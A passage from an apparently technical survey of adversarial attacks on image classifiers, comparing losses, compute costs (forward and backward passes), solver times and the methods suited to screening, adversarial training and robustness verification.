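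The results on which loss works better also conflict with earlier ones. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of the comparisons, while Croce and Hein had found DLR several points stronger on average. Their 43 networks included defences that mask gradients, against which cross-entropy does especially badly. Running both losses takes twice as much computation but avoids having to choose one in advance.

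An attack's ranking also depends on how its results are summarised. On ordinary digit networks, DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy steeply at very small L2 distances but never quite got it below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget needed to get below 1%, so both counted as failures. The Carlini-Wagner method succeeded with a normalised budget of 0.24, and the best recombined attack needed only 0.12. There was much less room for improvement under L-infinity distance, where the best recombined attack improved on Auto-PGD by only 8%.

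### What each method costs

A forward pass computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass computes one gradient. Counting them gives a fairer comparison than timing programs of uneven quality. For one image, ten classes and a search that runs to its limit, the usual settings require roughly:

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 1 |
| DeepFool, three rounds | 3 | 30 |
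| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 40 |
| JSMA on a digit, 56 rounds | 56 | 112 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| AutoAttack | 6,900 | 1,900 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, nine values of c | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The count leaves out work done outside the network, such as scoring the pairs of pixels in each round of JSMA with logits. The Carlini-Wagner figure is a maximum that the method rarely needs. Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 steps per value of c came within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time.

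Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact running times because they had made their L2 program 10 to 100 times faster by running many images at once, and had not done the same for the others. They roughly estimated that their L0 method took 2 to 10 times as long as JSMA, which they had already made 50 times faster.

Running time depends on more than the number of passes. In AttackBench, Auto-PGD tied with DDN for L2 distance on CIFAR-10 and used fewer passes, but it took two and a half times as long.

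Solver time does not convert into passes through the network. Across Tjeng and colleagues' digit networks, the average number of linear programs solved per image ranged from two to 4,641. It is easier to judge the solver time by the results. For the network trained at ε = 0.1, the solver found 27 vulnerable images that PGD had missed and proved the other 9,562 robust in about 10 hours on eight processors. At ε = 0.4, it found 976 such vulnerable images in about 14 hours.

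Those times are for Gurobi, a commercial solver. With the free solver GLPK, the search took ten times as long per image on the first network, and it hit the time limit so often that it found fewer vulnerable images than PGD (3.50% against 4.11%).

### Which method for which job

For quick screening, PGD with 10 to 20 steps and a few random starts is a good first choice, provided that it stops at the first success. On an undefended model, it usually finds an adversarial example within a few steps. The fast gradient sign method needs even less compute, but its failure to find an adversarial example is almost no evidence that the model is robust. If PGD fails on many images, the next step is AutoAttack, followed by the checks for masked gradients.

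Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples for every batch, so speed matters more than closeness. With eight PGD steps per batch, training takes about nine times as long as usual. With the Carlini-Wagner method, it would take thousands of times as long. Training also doesn't need the closest example, because it aims to lower the worst loss within the perturbation budget. A single gradient step is too weak, because networks trained that way often remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. The 4.2-fold gain in robustness that Carlini, Katz and colleagues proved is good evidence for using PGD here, though it comes from a very small network.

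σ-zero is now the preferred method for changing as few features as possible, at least for images. Cinà and colleagues did not include JSMA among the six L0 programs they ran on CIFAR-10, so AttackBench doesn't show how far behind it is. JSMA had already done clearly worse than the Carlini-Wagner L0 method, however. It remains useful for binary data, where its large steps are the only ones possible.

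The best way to find the smallest distance is to run several methods and keep the closest result. For L2 distance, DDN is a good first method because it takes little compute. For L-infinity, targeted Auto-PGD can be run repeatedly with a smaller ε each time. The methods should start from different points and target different classes, or they may all stop at the same boundary. If the network is small enough, a solver can then start from the closest example found, as Reluplex did, and either find a closer one or prove that none exists.

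Only a verifier can prove that there is no adversarial example. Running PGD first leaves fewer images to verify. If the verifier runs out of time on some images, the error rate is known only as a range. For one network trained on PGD examples, Tjeng and colleagues found that between 4.21% and 7.21% of the images were misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 0.1. PGD alone had given an estimate of 4.10%.
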